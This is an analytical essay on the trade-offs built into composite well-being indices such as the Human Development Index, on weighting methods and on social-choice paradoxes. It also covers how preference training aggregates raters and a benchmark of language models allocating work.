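Costa Ricans and Kuwaitis live almost equally long, but the price of an extra year of life is nearly three times as high in Kuwait. These prices apply to small changes, and making up for a whole lost year takes slightly more income, about $61 per person in the poor country. A government there could lower life expectancy by a year, raise average income by $65 and still report progress in human development.

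By the same method, an extra year of schooling for the average adult in Costa Rica would raise the score as much as an increase in incomes of about $5,700, or a quarter. It would also offset a loss of more than two and a half years of life expectancy. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion found that the value of extra schooling implied by the 2010 formula was many times its economic returns. Somebody who thinks education matters far beyond the wages it brings could accept that, but they would still have to explain why a year of schooling should be worth more than two and a half years of life.

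### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

When the new formula appeared, Ravallion (2011) calculated the price it set on a year of life in each country, in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. The price was lowest in Zimbabwe, at $0.51, followed by Liberia, at $5.51, and it reached about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

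The derivation above reproduces his figure for Zimbabwe. In the 2010 report, the country's income was $176 per person, its life expectancy was 47, and the income scale began at $163. The price of an extra year of life expectancy is therefore 176 × ln(176 ÷ 163) ÷ 27, or $0.50. Under the old formula it would have been about $18.

Most of that fall happened because Zimbabwe's income was only 8 percent above the bottom of the scale. This put its income figure close to zero, and even a tiny increase in a factor that small raises the product by a large percentage. If the scale had begun at $100, as it does now, the price of a year of life would have been $3.69, seven times as much, with no change in how Zimbabweans lived.

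Ravallion's blog post *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index* calculates what Zimbabwe would have needed to catch up with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which ranked second from last. Through health alone, it would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years. Through schooling alone, it would have needed to go from 8.2 years of schooling to 41. But raising income by $64 per person, to $240, would have been enough. UNDP had created the index to draw attention away from economic growth, yet under the new formula growth was Zimbabwe's only practical way to move up the ranking.

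Ravallion acknowledged that Zimbabwe was an extreme case, but the switch to the geometric mean lowered the price of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. With the scales held fixed, the switch lowers the price wherever the income figure is below the health figure, as it is in most countries. The price was under 2 percent of income in the two poorest countries and about 10 percent in rich ones. Rich people can and do spend more to live longer, and Ravallion left open how far a measure of progress should build in that inequality. He was puzzled to find such a formula in reports that had argued for better health care for twenty years, and suspected that its designers had not adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable.

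### What the prices mean

The office that produces the index disagreed. Its head of research, Rodríguez (2010), wrote in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that the HDI is "an index of capabilities", not a utility function or a social welfare function. On this account, a year of life has a much higher price in rich countries because extra income adds very little to capabilities there, so it takes a lot of income to match a year of life. Societies may value things other than capabilities, so he considered it a mistake to read the trade-offs as values of anything.

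This explanation is reasonable for the $9,000 but less so for the fifty-one cents. If the index measures capabilities, its formula implies that an extra fifty-one cents a year did as much for what Zimbabweans could do and be as an extra year of life, which is still hard to believe. Ravallion also pointed out, in his paper on mashup indices, that Sen's writings on capabilities contain no guidance about how much income should count as equal to a year of life.

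In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion pointed out that Rodríguez had called the trade-offs irrelevant in his reply, yet defended the new formula for ending perfect substitution, which is about trade-offs. Ravallion added that the low prices in poor countries resulted not only from how the formula treats income but also from the reduced weight on longevity.

Under the old formula, an extra year of life added about 0.0056 to any country's score. Under the new one, it added 0.0017 in Zimbabwe, less than a third as much, so Ravallion was right that longevity had lost weight there. But in a country near the top of the index, with a score of 0.94 and a life expectancy of 81, an extra year added about 0.005, only three times as much as in Zimbabwe. Almost all of the 17,000-fold difference in price must therefore come from the income side, as Rodríguez said.

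Rodríguez and two colleagues on the 2010 report, Jeni Klugman and Hyung-Jin Choi, gave a longer defence in *The HDI 2010* (2011). According to Ravallion, they argued that the index's trade-offs do not express values, because no government is likely to pursue the HDI as its only goal and the index is not a complete measure of human development. He accepted the premise but not the conclusion. Anyone who uses the HDI to measure well-being needs to know how much extra income offsets a given loss of health in the index, whether or not anybody tries to maximise it.

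Fleurbaey went further and argued that a year of life *should* add less to the score of a poor country. He was answering the economist Sudhir Anand, who preferred the old formula because it gave a year of life the same weight for rich and poor. In *On Human Development Indicators*, Fleurbaey (2018) asks the reader to imagine living one extra year. Anyone would rather spend it with the income and education of Italy than with those of Zimbabwe, so the year adds more to a person's well-being in Italy. Saving Italian lives need not come first, though, because a separate step that ranks the state of the whole world can give priority to the worst-off countries. UNDP publishes the national scores without that step, and Fleurbaey thinks this is why readers mistake a smaller gain for a less important one.

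His argument justifies giving a year of life somewhat less weight in Zimbabwe than in Italy, perhaps by a factor of three, but it does not address the price the score puts on a year of life within Zimbabwe. If a policy there raised average income by a dollar and shortened lives by a year, the national score would rise. Giving poor countries more priority in a world ranking cannot correct this, because any ranking that counts a higher national score as better will also count the policy as an improvement.

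Fleurbaey argues that when an index uses a geometric mean, the zero in each dimension should mark a condition so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Zero years of formal schooling doesn't meet that standard, because people who can't read may still have rich lives and have usually learned a great deal from their families. He therefore suggests setting the zero of the schooling scale below zero years of schooling. Builders who don't do this should check that their conclusions don't depend on where they put the zeros.

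Ravallion's solution was an index that the economist Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003. It raises each rescaled figure to a power below one and adds the results. Extra health still counts for more where health is poor, but a low income no longer reduces the weight on a year of life, because the formula adds instead of multiplying.

In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, the economist Eduardo Zambrano finds that Chakravarty's alternative indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. He traces both faults to particular axioms, drops those axioms and builds an index whose trade-offs come partly from asking the public. The paradox makes it hard to choose a formula by testing it against common sense, because people's intuitions about trade-offs and about which countries do better can favour different formulas.

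### Weights at one level and prices at another

Ravallion borrowed the term "mashup" from web developers, who use it for applications that combine data from several sources. Producers of mashup indices, including the HDI, usually publish the weights on broad headings, such as a third each for health, schooling and income. Ravallion found that they almost never state the tradeoff that matters to people, which is how much income the index treats as equal to an extra year of life or schooling. He also found no sign that they had considered these tradeoffs when choosing their formulas.

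His most uncomfortable example is the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which Sabina Alkire and Maria Emma Santos developed for the same 2010 report. It gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. Health has two indicators, so child mortality gets a sixth of the total weight. Living standards has six, so each of those gets an eighteenth. The index therefore counts the death of a child as equal to three living-standards indicators combined, such as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. It is hard to imagine anyone proposing this equivalence directly, but it follows from the seemingly harmless choice to weight the three headings equally.

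An index that averages rankings is even harder to interpret. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index averaged each country's ranks on ten measures. If a country made it a day quicker to open a business, the effect on its score depended on how many other countries it overtook by doing so, and nobody could calculate that effect from the formula alone.

Ravallion also doubts that one set of weights can suit everybody. Access to a school matters more to a household with children than to one without. A single formula cannot reflect that difference, or differences between countries.

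### Ways to choose the weights

A builder who considers equal weights arbitrary can choose another method, but each of the six methods that Decancq and Lugo (2008) compare in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* depends on a value judgement.

| Method | Where the weights come from | What the builder has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The same number for every dimension | The resulting prices are fair |
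| Frequency-based | The share of people who lack something | How common a hardship is determines how much it matters |
| Most favourable | For each person or country, the weights that give it the highest score | Being good at something makes it more important |
| Statistical | Correlations among the indicators | Patterns in the data reveal what is good for people |
| Regression | How strongly each dimension predicts an outcome such as life satisfaction | That outcome is the right standard |
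| Normative | The views of the public, experts or officials | The people consulted may decide for everyone else |

Equal weights, like any others, determine how large a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another. For this reason, Decancq and Lugo call it a fallacy to defend them, as builders often do, as the choice of someone who doesn't know which dimension matters most. A builder can also change every trade-off in the index while keeping the weights equal, as UNDP did in 2010.

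Data-driven methods of setting weights can give strange results, and some still depend on the builder's opinion. When weights are based on frequency, some builders give a rare hardship more weight because it is worse to lack what everyone else has, while others give it less because fewer people are at risk. There is no way to tell from the data which is right. Another method gives each country the weights that favour it most. This avoids judging a country by somebody else's priorities, but it rewards a government that neglects its hospitals with a low weight on health.

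Statistical methods often reduce the weight of indicators that move together, to avoid counting the same thing twice. When the builders of the Environmental Sustainability Index tried principal component analysis, one of the most common of these methods, it gave some indicators negative weights, so an improvement in those indicators would have lowered the score. Correcting for overlap is also a questionable aim, because if the same people are poor, ill and badly educated, the overlap may be the worst thing about their society, and the correction would hide it. Decancq and Lugo consider these techniques useful for combining several indicators of one dimension, such as different measures of health, but unsuitable for weighting one dimension against another.

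Regression ties the weights more directly to people's lives. A researcher can ask people how satisfied they are, estimate how much health and income each contribute to the answers, and use those estimates as weights. But if life satisfaction is a good measure of well-being, the researcher could use it instead of the index. If it is a poor measure, because people adapt to hardship or differ in temperament, the weights will have the same faults. The method makes more sense when the index has a narrow purpose. Ravallion suggests that an index meant to identify business rules that hold back growth could take its weights from evidence on growth.

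Researchers can also set weights by asking people. In the Maldives, respondents to a household survey ranked aspects of their standard of living by importance, and researchers turned the average ranking into weights. In another study, 400 German experts divided a budget of points among indicators of air pollution. Their answers were very consistent, although the experts came from very different social backgrounds. Decancq and Lugo think such methods are the most likely to produce reasonable trade-offs between dimensions. They also warn that organisers may choose an unrepresentative group, that powerful interests may pressure it, and that any average imposes some people's priorities on others.

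Survey answers about weights also depend on how the question is worded. Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire asked development researchers around the world to rate each component of the HDI from 0 to 10, and the average weights did not differ statistically from equal ones. This is the best evidence that equal weights are more than a convenience. But the respondents rated importance, and someone can call health and income equally important without agreeing to give up a year of life for fifty-one cents. A survey question would have to state that price to find out whether they accept it.

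Decancq and Lugo would judge any set of weights by the trade-offs it implies. They add that an index may not need exact weights, because people who can't agree on a number may still agree on a range. But a range leaves some comparisons unsettled, since one country may rank above another at one end of the range and below it at the other.

### Whether results survive other weights

How many comparisons depend on the choice of weights varies with the data. A study of 329 American metropolitan areas found that, with suitable weights, 134 could rank first for quality of life and 150 could rank last. Fifty-nine could rank either first or last. Decancq and Lugo cite this as a striking example of how much weights can matter.

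The HDI is much less sensitive to changes in its weights. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) tested whether improvements in countries' scores would survive such changes. It covered 123 countries over six periods between 1980 and 2013. The weights on health and education could each range from 0.1 to 0.7, and the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.8. An improvement counted as robust only if the score did not fall under any combination of weights in those ranges. Checking the five most extreme combinations was enough, because a result that holds at those five also holds at every combination in between.

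Under the geometric formula, 36 of the 123 countries, or 29 percent, had a robust improvement in all six periods, compared with 33 under the old arithmetic formula. The abstract of the 2016 version, *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, describes this result as more than two-thirds of improvements between 1980 and 2013 failing the test. That description is easy to misread, because a country failed if it lacked a robust improvement in even one of the six periods. When Seth and McGillivray compared 1980 directly with 2013, all 123 scores had risen, and 111 of the rises were robust. Over the six shorter periods, 107 countries had robust improvements in at least four.

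The failures came largely from income, the most volatile of the three dimensions. Between 1980 and 1985, health held steady or improved in 117 countries and education in 113, but income did so in only 69. A country where people lived longer but earned less had progressed under some weights and declined under others. The choice of weights therefore matters much more when judging progress over five years than over three decades.

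Seth and McGillivray cite earlier work which found that over 90 percent of comparisons between pairs of countries on the Human Development Index (HDI) from 1998 to 2004 held when each weight varied between a quarter and a half, and nearly 70 percent held under any weights. But another team varied the weights, the rescaling and the averaging method together, and could reverse nearly 75 percent of the comparisons for 2002.

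A high correlation between two versions of an index can also hide large changes in a single country's rank. The World Bank reported a correlation of 0.98 between its usual Doing Business ranking and one based on a different statistical method, but Ravallion noticed that one country fell from about 50th to 80th.

Rankings change little under new weights mainly because the dimensions move together. Countries with long lives also tend to have more schooling and higher incomes, so they lead on almost any formula. Ravallion observes that if the dimensions were perfectly correlated, the weights would make no difference, but there would also be no point in combining them. But policy decisions often trade one dimension against another. The plant in Birch raises income and shortens lives, and whether it improves the score depends entirely on how much income the index treats as equal to a year of life.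 A system could therefore use an index with very stable rankings and still make decisions that would change with a small adjustment to the weights.

### The case for keeping the index

Even so, the HDI has advantages over GDP, the figure it was meant to challenge. Kuwait ranks 29 places lower on the HDI than on income per person, and Georgia ranks 18 places higher, differences that income figures alone would not show. GDP also, in a sense, prices a year of life at zero unless longer lives raise output. Klugman and colleagues attribute the index's popularity to its simplicity and to its message that development is much more than economic growth. A better-justified formula that few people understood might have done less to spread that message.

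UNDP also had a good reason to change to a geometric mean, which, as Fleurbaey notes, penalises a country that grows rich from natural resources while much of its population lacks adequate health care and education. The prices at the bottom of the scale are a serious fault, but UNDP could reduce them by moving the floor, as the example of Zimbabwe showed, and keep the penalty for uneven development. Ravallion could find the problem within weeks of publication because the formula and its bounds are public.

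The HDI is defensible for comparing countries over decades. Its defenders are right that nobody designed it to run a government, but an AI system with the HDI as its objective function would use it that way. In Zimbabwe in 2010, such a system would have had a reason to accept any policy that raised average income by a dollar and shortened life expectancy by a year.

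## Adding up the well-being of different people

The Human Development Index combines national averages, so it contains no information about who lives long or who earns a lot. If a government took income from its poorest citizens and gave the same amount to its richest, the score would not change. A score for a whole society needs a second step that combines the well-being of different people, such as counting Birch's poorer half twice.

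### Hardships that fall on the same people

Correcting each average for inequality can still miss people who are badly off in several dimensions at once. Suppose the village of Cedar has two residents, one who scores 0.8 on both health and income and one who scores 0.2 on both. In the village of Elm, one resident scores 0.8 on health and 0.2 on income, and the other scores the reverse. Average health and average income are 0.5 in both villages, and each dimension is just as unequal in Elm as in Cedar. An index that handles one dimension at a time therefore gives the villages the same score, although only Cedar has a resident who is both ill and poor.

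Fleurbaey points out that UNDP's own inequality-adjusted version of the index can't tell Cedar from Elm either. The method is practical because a country can take its health figures from one survey and its income figures from another. To tell Cedar from Elm, statisticians need a survey that records the health and income of the same people, and many countries don't have one.

With such data, a builder can calculate each person's well-being first and then add up across people. This takes two parameters. The first, complementarity, which Fleurbaey writes as γ (gamma), sets how much being well off in one dimension and badly off in another lowers a person's well-being. The second, inequality aversion, is ρ (rho) in the social welfare function.

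If γ is 0, each person's well-being is the plain average of their health and income. Cedar's residents are then at 0.8 and 0.2 while Elm's are both at 0.5, and any aversion to inequality between residents puts Elm ahead. If γ is 2, the formula penalises a gap between a person's health and income, which lowers both of Elm's residents to 0.32 and leaves Cedar's at 0.8 and 0.2. With no aversion to inequality between residents, Cedar is then ahead by 0.50 to 0.32. If ρ is also 2, the villages tie at 0.32.

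Fleurbaey shows that this holds generally. Concentrating hardships on the same people lowers a score only if ρ is greater than γ. If γ is greater, the score is higher when the ill person is also the poor one. A builder could easily cause this by accident by strengthening the penalty for unbalanced development without changing inequality aversion.

### How much priority the worse off should get

Once each person has a well-being figure, the formula introduced with Alder and Birch adds them up:

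W = ( (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ) )^(1/(1−ρ))

Economists call W the equally-distributed equivalent because everyone having W would be just as good as the actual distribution. When ρ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so they use the limit of W as ρ approaches 1, which is the geometric mean.

Two more hypothetical villages, Hazel and Oak, have three residents each. Hazel's residents live modestly and are roughly equally well off. Oak's are better off on average, but one is far worse off than the other two.

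| | Hazel | Oak | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the residents | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | |
| W when ρ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Oak |
| W when ρ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | Oak, narrowly |
| W when ρ = 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | Hazel |

The ranking reverses at a ρ of just under 1.1. Few people have an opinion about whether ρ should be 1 or 2, but they may have one about the trade-offs that follow from each value. The formula weights a small gain to a person in proportion to u^(−ρ). Oak's best-off resident has 4.5 times the well-being of its worst-off resident, so at ρ = 1 a small gain to the worst-off resident counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain to the best-off. At ρ = 2 it counts about 20 times as much, so a small transfer from the best-off to the worst-off would raise W even if 95 percent of it were lost on the way. As ρ rises further, W approaches the well-being of the worst-off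 person, and everyone else's well-being counts for less and less.

Political philosophies differ over ρ. According to Fleurbaey, utilitarians set ρ at zero, adding up well-being with no extra weight for the worse off. They still favour poor people when distributing money, because an extra $100 usually does more for someone who has little. Egalitarians judge a society by its worst-off members, while prioritarians give those members more weight but still count everyone else. Britain's Green Book and the Biden administration's cost-benefit guidance in the United States both allow extra weight for the poor only because money matters more to them, so both set ρ at zero for well-being itself.

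The philosophies also differ on who is worse off. Fleurbaey describes a libertarian measure that divides a household's income after taxes and benefits by its market earnings. A household that earns $200,000 and keeps $130,000 scores 0.65. One that earns $20,000 and ends up with $24,000 after benefits scores 1.2, so the measure ranks the richer household as worse off. A libertarian using this measure and an egalitarian would give extra weight to different households, even if both chose ρ = 2. Fleurbaey proposes a separate index for each school of thought.

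He also proposes dividing the decisions about the two aggregations between society and the individual. Society should choose the degree of inequality aversion by reasoned deliberation, because it settles conflicts between people. The weights on health and income should follow each person's own values, because they depend on what is good for that person. This proposal conflicts with one of the most natural ways of comparing people, although it seems sensible.

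### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two people and three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a ranking for society can meet a short list of modest conditions. This limits what a builder can achieve by asking people to rank options instead of comparing their well-being. Arrow's conditions require the method to work for any set of individual rankings and produce a complete, consistent ranking for society. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank it higher too. Society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences may always decide the outcome.

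This can happen with majority voting. Suppose three residents are choosing between a clinic, a school and a road. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the school, then the road, then the clinic. The third prefers the road, then the clinic, then the school. Two of the three prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the clinic, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

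Social welfare may still be measurable. Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's framework leaves out comparisons of well-being between people. Suppose a plan takes $1,000 from one resident and gives $500 to each of the other two. Two people rank the plan above the status quo and one ranks it below. The rankings are identical whether the loser is a millionaire or the poorest person in the village, so a method that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike. If the builder may also use levels of well-being, Arrow's theorem no longer applies to the formula for W, but somebody then has to say how one person's well-being compares with another's.

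### Ann, Ben and more of everything

Some of these comparisons look easy. In a lecture on the standard of living, which the Tanner Lectures (2024) put online, Sen describes a minimal rule called dominance. One life has a higher standard of living than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. A builder can apply this rule without choosing any weights, and it's hard to imagine anyone objecting to it.

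Yet the rule contradicts the idea that each person's own priorities should decide what is better for them. Let the first number in each pair stand for income and the second for health, both on the same scale. Ann cares mostly about health, and prefers (2, 10) to (11, 3). Ben cares mostly about income, and prefers (10, 2) to (3, 11). Four comparisons follow:

1. Ann with (2, 10) is better off than Ann with (11, 3), because that is what she prefers.
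2. Ann with (11, 3) is better off than Ben with (10, 2), because she has more of both.
3. Ben with (10, 2) is better off than Ben with (3, 11), because that is what he prefers.
4. Ben with (3, 11) is better off than Ann with (2, 10), because he has more of both.

Following the chain from start to finish, Ann with (2, 10) is better off than Ann with (2, 10), which is impossible.

The cycle doesn't require preferences this strong. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, show how to build it from any disagreement. Suppose only that Ann prefers (2.5, 10.5) to (10.5, 2.5) and Ben prefers the reverse. If their preferences are continuous, meaning that a small enough change doesn't reverse them, we can take a little from each person's preferred option and add a little to the other. A change of half a unit gives the four pairs above. If their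 preferences were weaker, a smaller change would work.

Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, note that the argument requires only that two people might disagree about one trade-off. Nobody has to compare Ann's happiness with Ben's, or even assume that Ann can rank every pair of lives. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, find the same tension when the disagreement comes from the norms of different communities.

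Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove a version for whole societies, which is directly relevant to an AI system that maximises a score. Suppose Ann now has (2, 10) and Ben has (10, 2). A reform would move Ann to (11, 3) and Ben to (3, 11), and both oppose it. The Pareto principle says that a change everyone considers worse is worse, so the government should drop the reform. But if we ignore who holds what, the reform replaces (10, 2) with (11, 3) and (2, 10) with (3, 11), raising every figure by 1.

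With equal weights, the composite score rises from 6 to 7 for both Ann and Ben, so it favours the reform. Because the two have equal scores both before and after the reform, no value of ρ changes this result. An AI system that maximised this score would carry out a reform that every affected person opposed, even if it gave great weight to reducing inequality.

Ann and Ben could resolve this particular case by swapping after the reform, if their goods were tradable. She would then have (3, 11) and he would have (11, 3), and both would prefer this to where they started. They could trade apples and oranges in a market, but Ben can't sell Ann his health. Fleurbaey and Trannoy observe that many of the goods that matter most for welfare, such as health and education, can't be traded.

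They also test a weaker egalitarian principle, under which a transfer is an improvement only if the giver has more of everything than the receiver both before and after. Almost anyone would call such a transfer fair, but approving all of them still contradicts the Pareto principle when people's preferences differ. With a fixed stock of goods, the two principles are compatible for two people but not for three or more. Letting one principle decide and using the other to break ties doesn't help, because the resulting ranking is still circular. A government that wanted only to compare small reforms would face the same conflict.

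### Which premise to give up

Somebody who accepts both principles could live with inconsistent judgements, but the designer of a score can't, because numbers can't rank situations in a circle. Any formula that gives Ann and Ben a number in each situation therefore violates either the principle of respecting their priorities or dominance, even if the designer hasn't noticed.

Conventional composite scores override people's own priorities. The Human Development Index applies one formula to everybody, as does the weighted sum that Ruan and colleagues propose for flourishing. There are sometimes good reasons to do this, such as Nussbaum's worry about women who have learned to expect little. Fleurbaey and Trannoy note that the black market in kidneys shows how much money poor people will accept for an organ, but they doubt that anyone should use this information to assess welfare. They also think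 dominance remains useful where nobody has reliable information about preferences. These are reasons to override some preferences in some circumstances, but a fixed formula overrides all of them.

Hoping to keep more of both principles, Sen proposed ranking two people only when every reasonable set of weights gives the same ranking, and leaving other cases open. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show that this doesn't solve the problem. In the example, (11, 3) is better than (10, 2) and (3, 11) is better than (2, 10) under every set of weights, so both comparisons between Ann and Ben still hold and the contradiction remains.

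Fleurbaey gives up dominance between people. One of the methods he recommends computes an equivalent income for each person by adjusting their actual income for how far their health is from a reference level, at the rate at which that person would trade health for income. Suppose a point of health is worth two points of income to Ann and half a point to Ben, which fits their preferences, and the reference level is 8. Before the reform, Ann's equivalent income is 2 + 2 × (10 − 8) = 6, and Ben's is 10 + ½ × (2 − 8) = 7. After it, hers is 1 and his is 4.5. Both fall, so the method ranks the reform as worse, in line with what both of them want. But it also rates Ann with income 11 and health 3 far below Ben with income 10 and health 2, although she has more of both. The defence is that Ann minds poor health much more than Ben does.

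The result depends on the reference level. If the level is 8, Ann is worse off than Ben before the reform, and an inequality-averse government would help her first. If the level is 7, her equivalent income is 8 and Ben's is 7.5, so the government would help Ben first. Fleurbaey acknowledges that having to pick a reference is a drawback. He suggests using a good or normal level, but reasonable doctors could disagree over whether normal health is a 7 or an 8.

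Tungodden and Vallentyne also weaken dominance, but in a different way. They allow comparisons between people only in a form that is sensitive to what each person considers a good life. Their theory is consistent, but in a wide range of cases it doesn't determine who is better off, and they leave extending it as a challenge for others. Unlike a philosopher, an official with one grant to award, or an AI system doing the official's job, can't leave those cases undecided.

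Pattanaik and Xu show that the problem extends to rights. Suppose a government ranks policies by people's well-being whenever everybody gains, and by rights or freedoms when some gain and others lose. This rule can't produce a ranking that is both consistent and continuous, even though it looks like a moderate way of including rights in a score. It has the same structure as Ann and Ben's case, with well-being in place of income and health.

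### How preference training adds people up

AI developers already combine different people's judgements whenever they train a model on pooled human feedback, and they seldom say which rule they use. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, many times over. The developers train a reward model, a system that gives each answer a single number, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that get high numbers. If the people comparing answers disagree, the reward model has to combine their views into one number for each answer.

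In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people differ in ways the data don't record, standard preference training in effect ranks answers by Borda count. Under this old voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it.

Suppose 100 people rank three possible replies to the user who was struggling to forgive a friend: one recommends therapy, one cites Scripture and one is vague. Sixty of them prefer therapy, then Scripture, then the vague reply. Forty prefer Scripture, then the vague reply, then therapy. If all 100 compare every pair, Scripture wins 140 comparisons, therapy wins 120 and the vague reply wins 40.

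| | Against therapy | Against Scripture | Against the vague reply | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Scripture | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Vague reply | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The scripture reply gets the highest reward, so the chatbot learns to cite scripture, although 60 out of 100 people prefer the therapy reply. If the developers had left out the vague reply, which was nobody's first choice, therapy would have won by 60 to 40. A result that depends on the vague reply in this way violates Arrow's condition that a third option must not change how two others are ranked.

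Borda count is a respectable rule, and choosing it is defensible here because nobody ranks the Scripture reply last, while 40 people rank therapy last. But the developers didn't choose it for that reason, and probably had no reason for choosing it. They also influence the result when they decide which replies to compare and which raters to hire. If religious raters had made up 20 percent of the group instead of 40, therapy would have won by 160 to 120. The make-up of the workforce therefore acts as an equity weight. Comparisons also record which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them, so a mild preference counts as much as a deep conviction.

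Later research has tried to preserve disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on the subject, up to October 2026. They accept that combining judgements into one reward can be useful when a system must choose an action, but they distinguish this from representing what people think. A model can represent disagreement by covering the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, or giving each answer as often as people in some population do.

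Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may match a population perfectly overall and still misrepresent everyone in it. In their invented example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group choose option A. The model predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second. Its overall figure of 50 percent is exactly right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Developers can catch this by checking groups separately, although smaller groups contain fewer respondents.

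Only 29 of the 70 works both stated which of these aims they pursued and tied it to data from an identified population. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within particular countries or social groups. Even achieving these aims fully would help some systems more than others, because a chatbot can describe several views about forgiveness to one user and take a different approach with the next, while a system that allocates the grant between Alder and Birch has to favour one of them.

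### Language models as allocators

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models allocate paid work. The researchers told each model that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to the town's 12 members, who received a commission for every task whether or not they solved it. The members were smaller language models of very different ability, and the tasks were mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. If a member failed, the mayor could give the task to another member. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks in which the same members tended to do well throughout.

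The mayor's instructions were to be both fair and efficient. After each assignment, it saw the members' track records and two running measures. One was efficiency, the number of correct answers divided by their computing cost. The other was the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 as one person gets everything. It equals the average gap between all pairs of members, including each member paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean. For two members with 70 and 30 tasks, it would be 0.2.

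The final score multiplies the two:

Score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

Shi and colleagues chose multiplication so that no model could score well by pursuing one aim and sacrificing the other entirely. *The AI Economist* similarly multiplied equality by productivity for its simulated tax system. The table shows some of the results, along with three simple rules the researchers ran for comparison.

| | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
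|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the member with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Pick from the most efficient members | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Pick at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. The rule that cared only about efficiency beat all of them despite a fairness score of 0.25, a kind of result that Shi and colleagues had multiplied the two scores to prevent. Multiplication treats a 1 percent gain in fairness as equal to a 1 percent gain in efficiency, so a very high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. The ranking also depends on the exponent for fairness, which the researchers set at 1. Squaring fairness before multiplying would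 double its weight. Random assignment would then beat every model, and the efficiency rule would fall to the bottom, level with GPT-5 High, though these scores are approximate because they are recalculated from the published averages.

Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that the models made poor assignments. They conclude instead that most of the models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation and sacrifice equality for productivity, but no model's efficiency exceeded 70, while the simple rule reached 122. GPT-5 High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3-0324, so a preference for efficiency can't explain its low rank. Part of the problem was that several models relied more on the members' initial test scores than on their results. Grok 4's assignments had a correlation of 0.88 with those initial scores and only 0.26 with the members' actual efficiency.

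"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word. In the simulation, a member's welfare is the number of tasks they receive. Moving a task from one member to another leaves total welfare the same, so a utilitarian would not care who got it. If each extra task mattered less to members who already had many, a utilitarian would divide the tasks evenly. The efficiency measure is the number of correct answers per unit of computing cost, which measures output rather than anyone's well-being.

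The more useful experiments changed the prompts. Adding a reward for equal distribution or a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across the ten models tested. Efficiency fell by about 7 points with the reward and 6 with the penalty. Appeals to fairness as a principle had less effect. Limiting the models to a one-sentence explanation reduced fairness. Figures in the paper's appendix suggest that inequality rose in eight of nine models under this limit, while efficiency improved in only five. A sentence in a prompt, or a length limit that an engineer sets to save money, can therefore act like a change in inequality aversion. With the formula for W, people can at least look up the value of ρ and argue about it.

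The simulation can't show how a model would treat human beings. Its members have no needs, and nothing bad happens to one that gets no work. A parent of a newborn might want fewer tasks, but the simulated members can't, so an equal count is always the fairest outcome in the simulation. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage the work better, but that would not settle what the score should reward. If Ann and Ben received the same number of tasks, the Gini coefficient would be zero even if both wanted something else.

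## Whether values can share one scale at all

Ann and Ben disagreed about how much income a point of health is worth, but each had an answer. Many people have no such rate in mind, and some philosophers argue that often no such rate exists. If they are right, a composite score gives exact answers to some questions that have no exact answer.

### Disagreement, ignorance and missing weights

Suppose Birch's council has to vote on the plant that would add $2,000 to average income and take a year off life expectancy. The councillors might disagree because some value a year of life at $1,000 and others at $5,000. They might all believe there is a right price but not know what it is. Or there might be no right price. The council would argue in all three cases, so they would look much the same to an observer. A vote can settle a disagreement and research can reduce ignorance, but neither can discover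 the right price if there isn't one.

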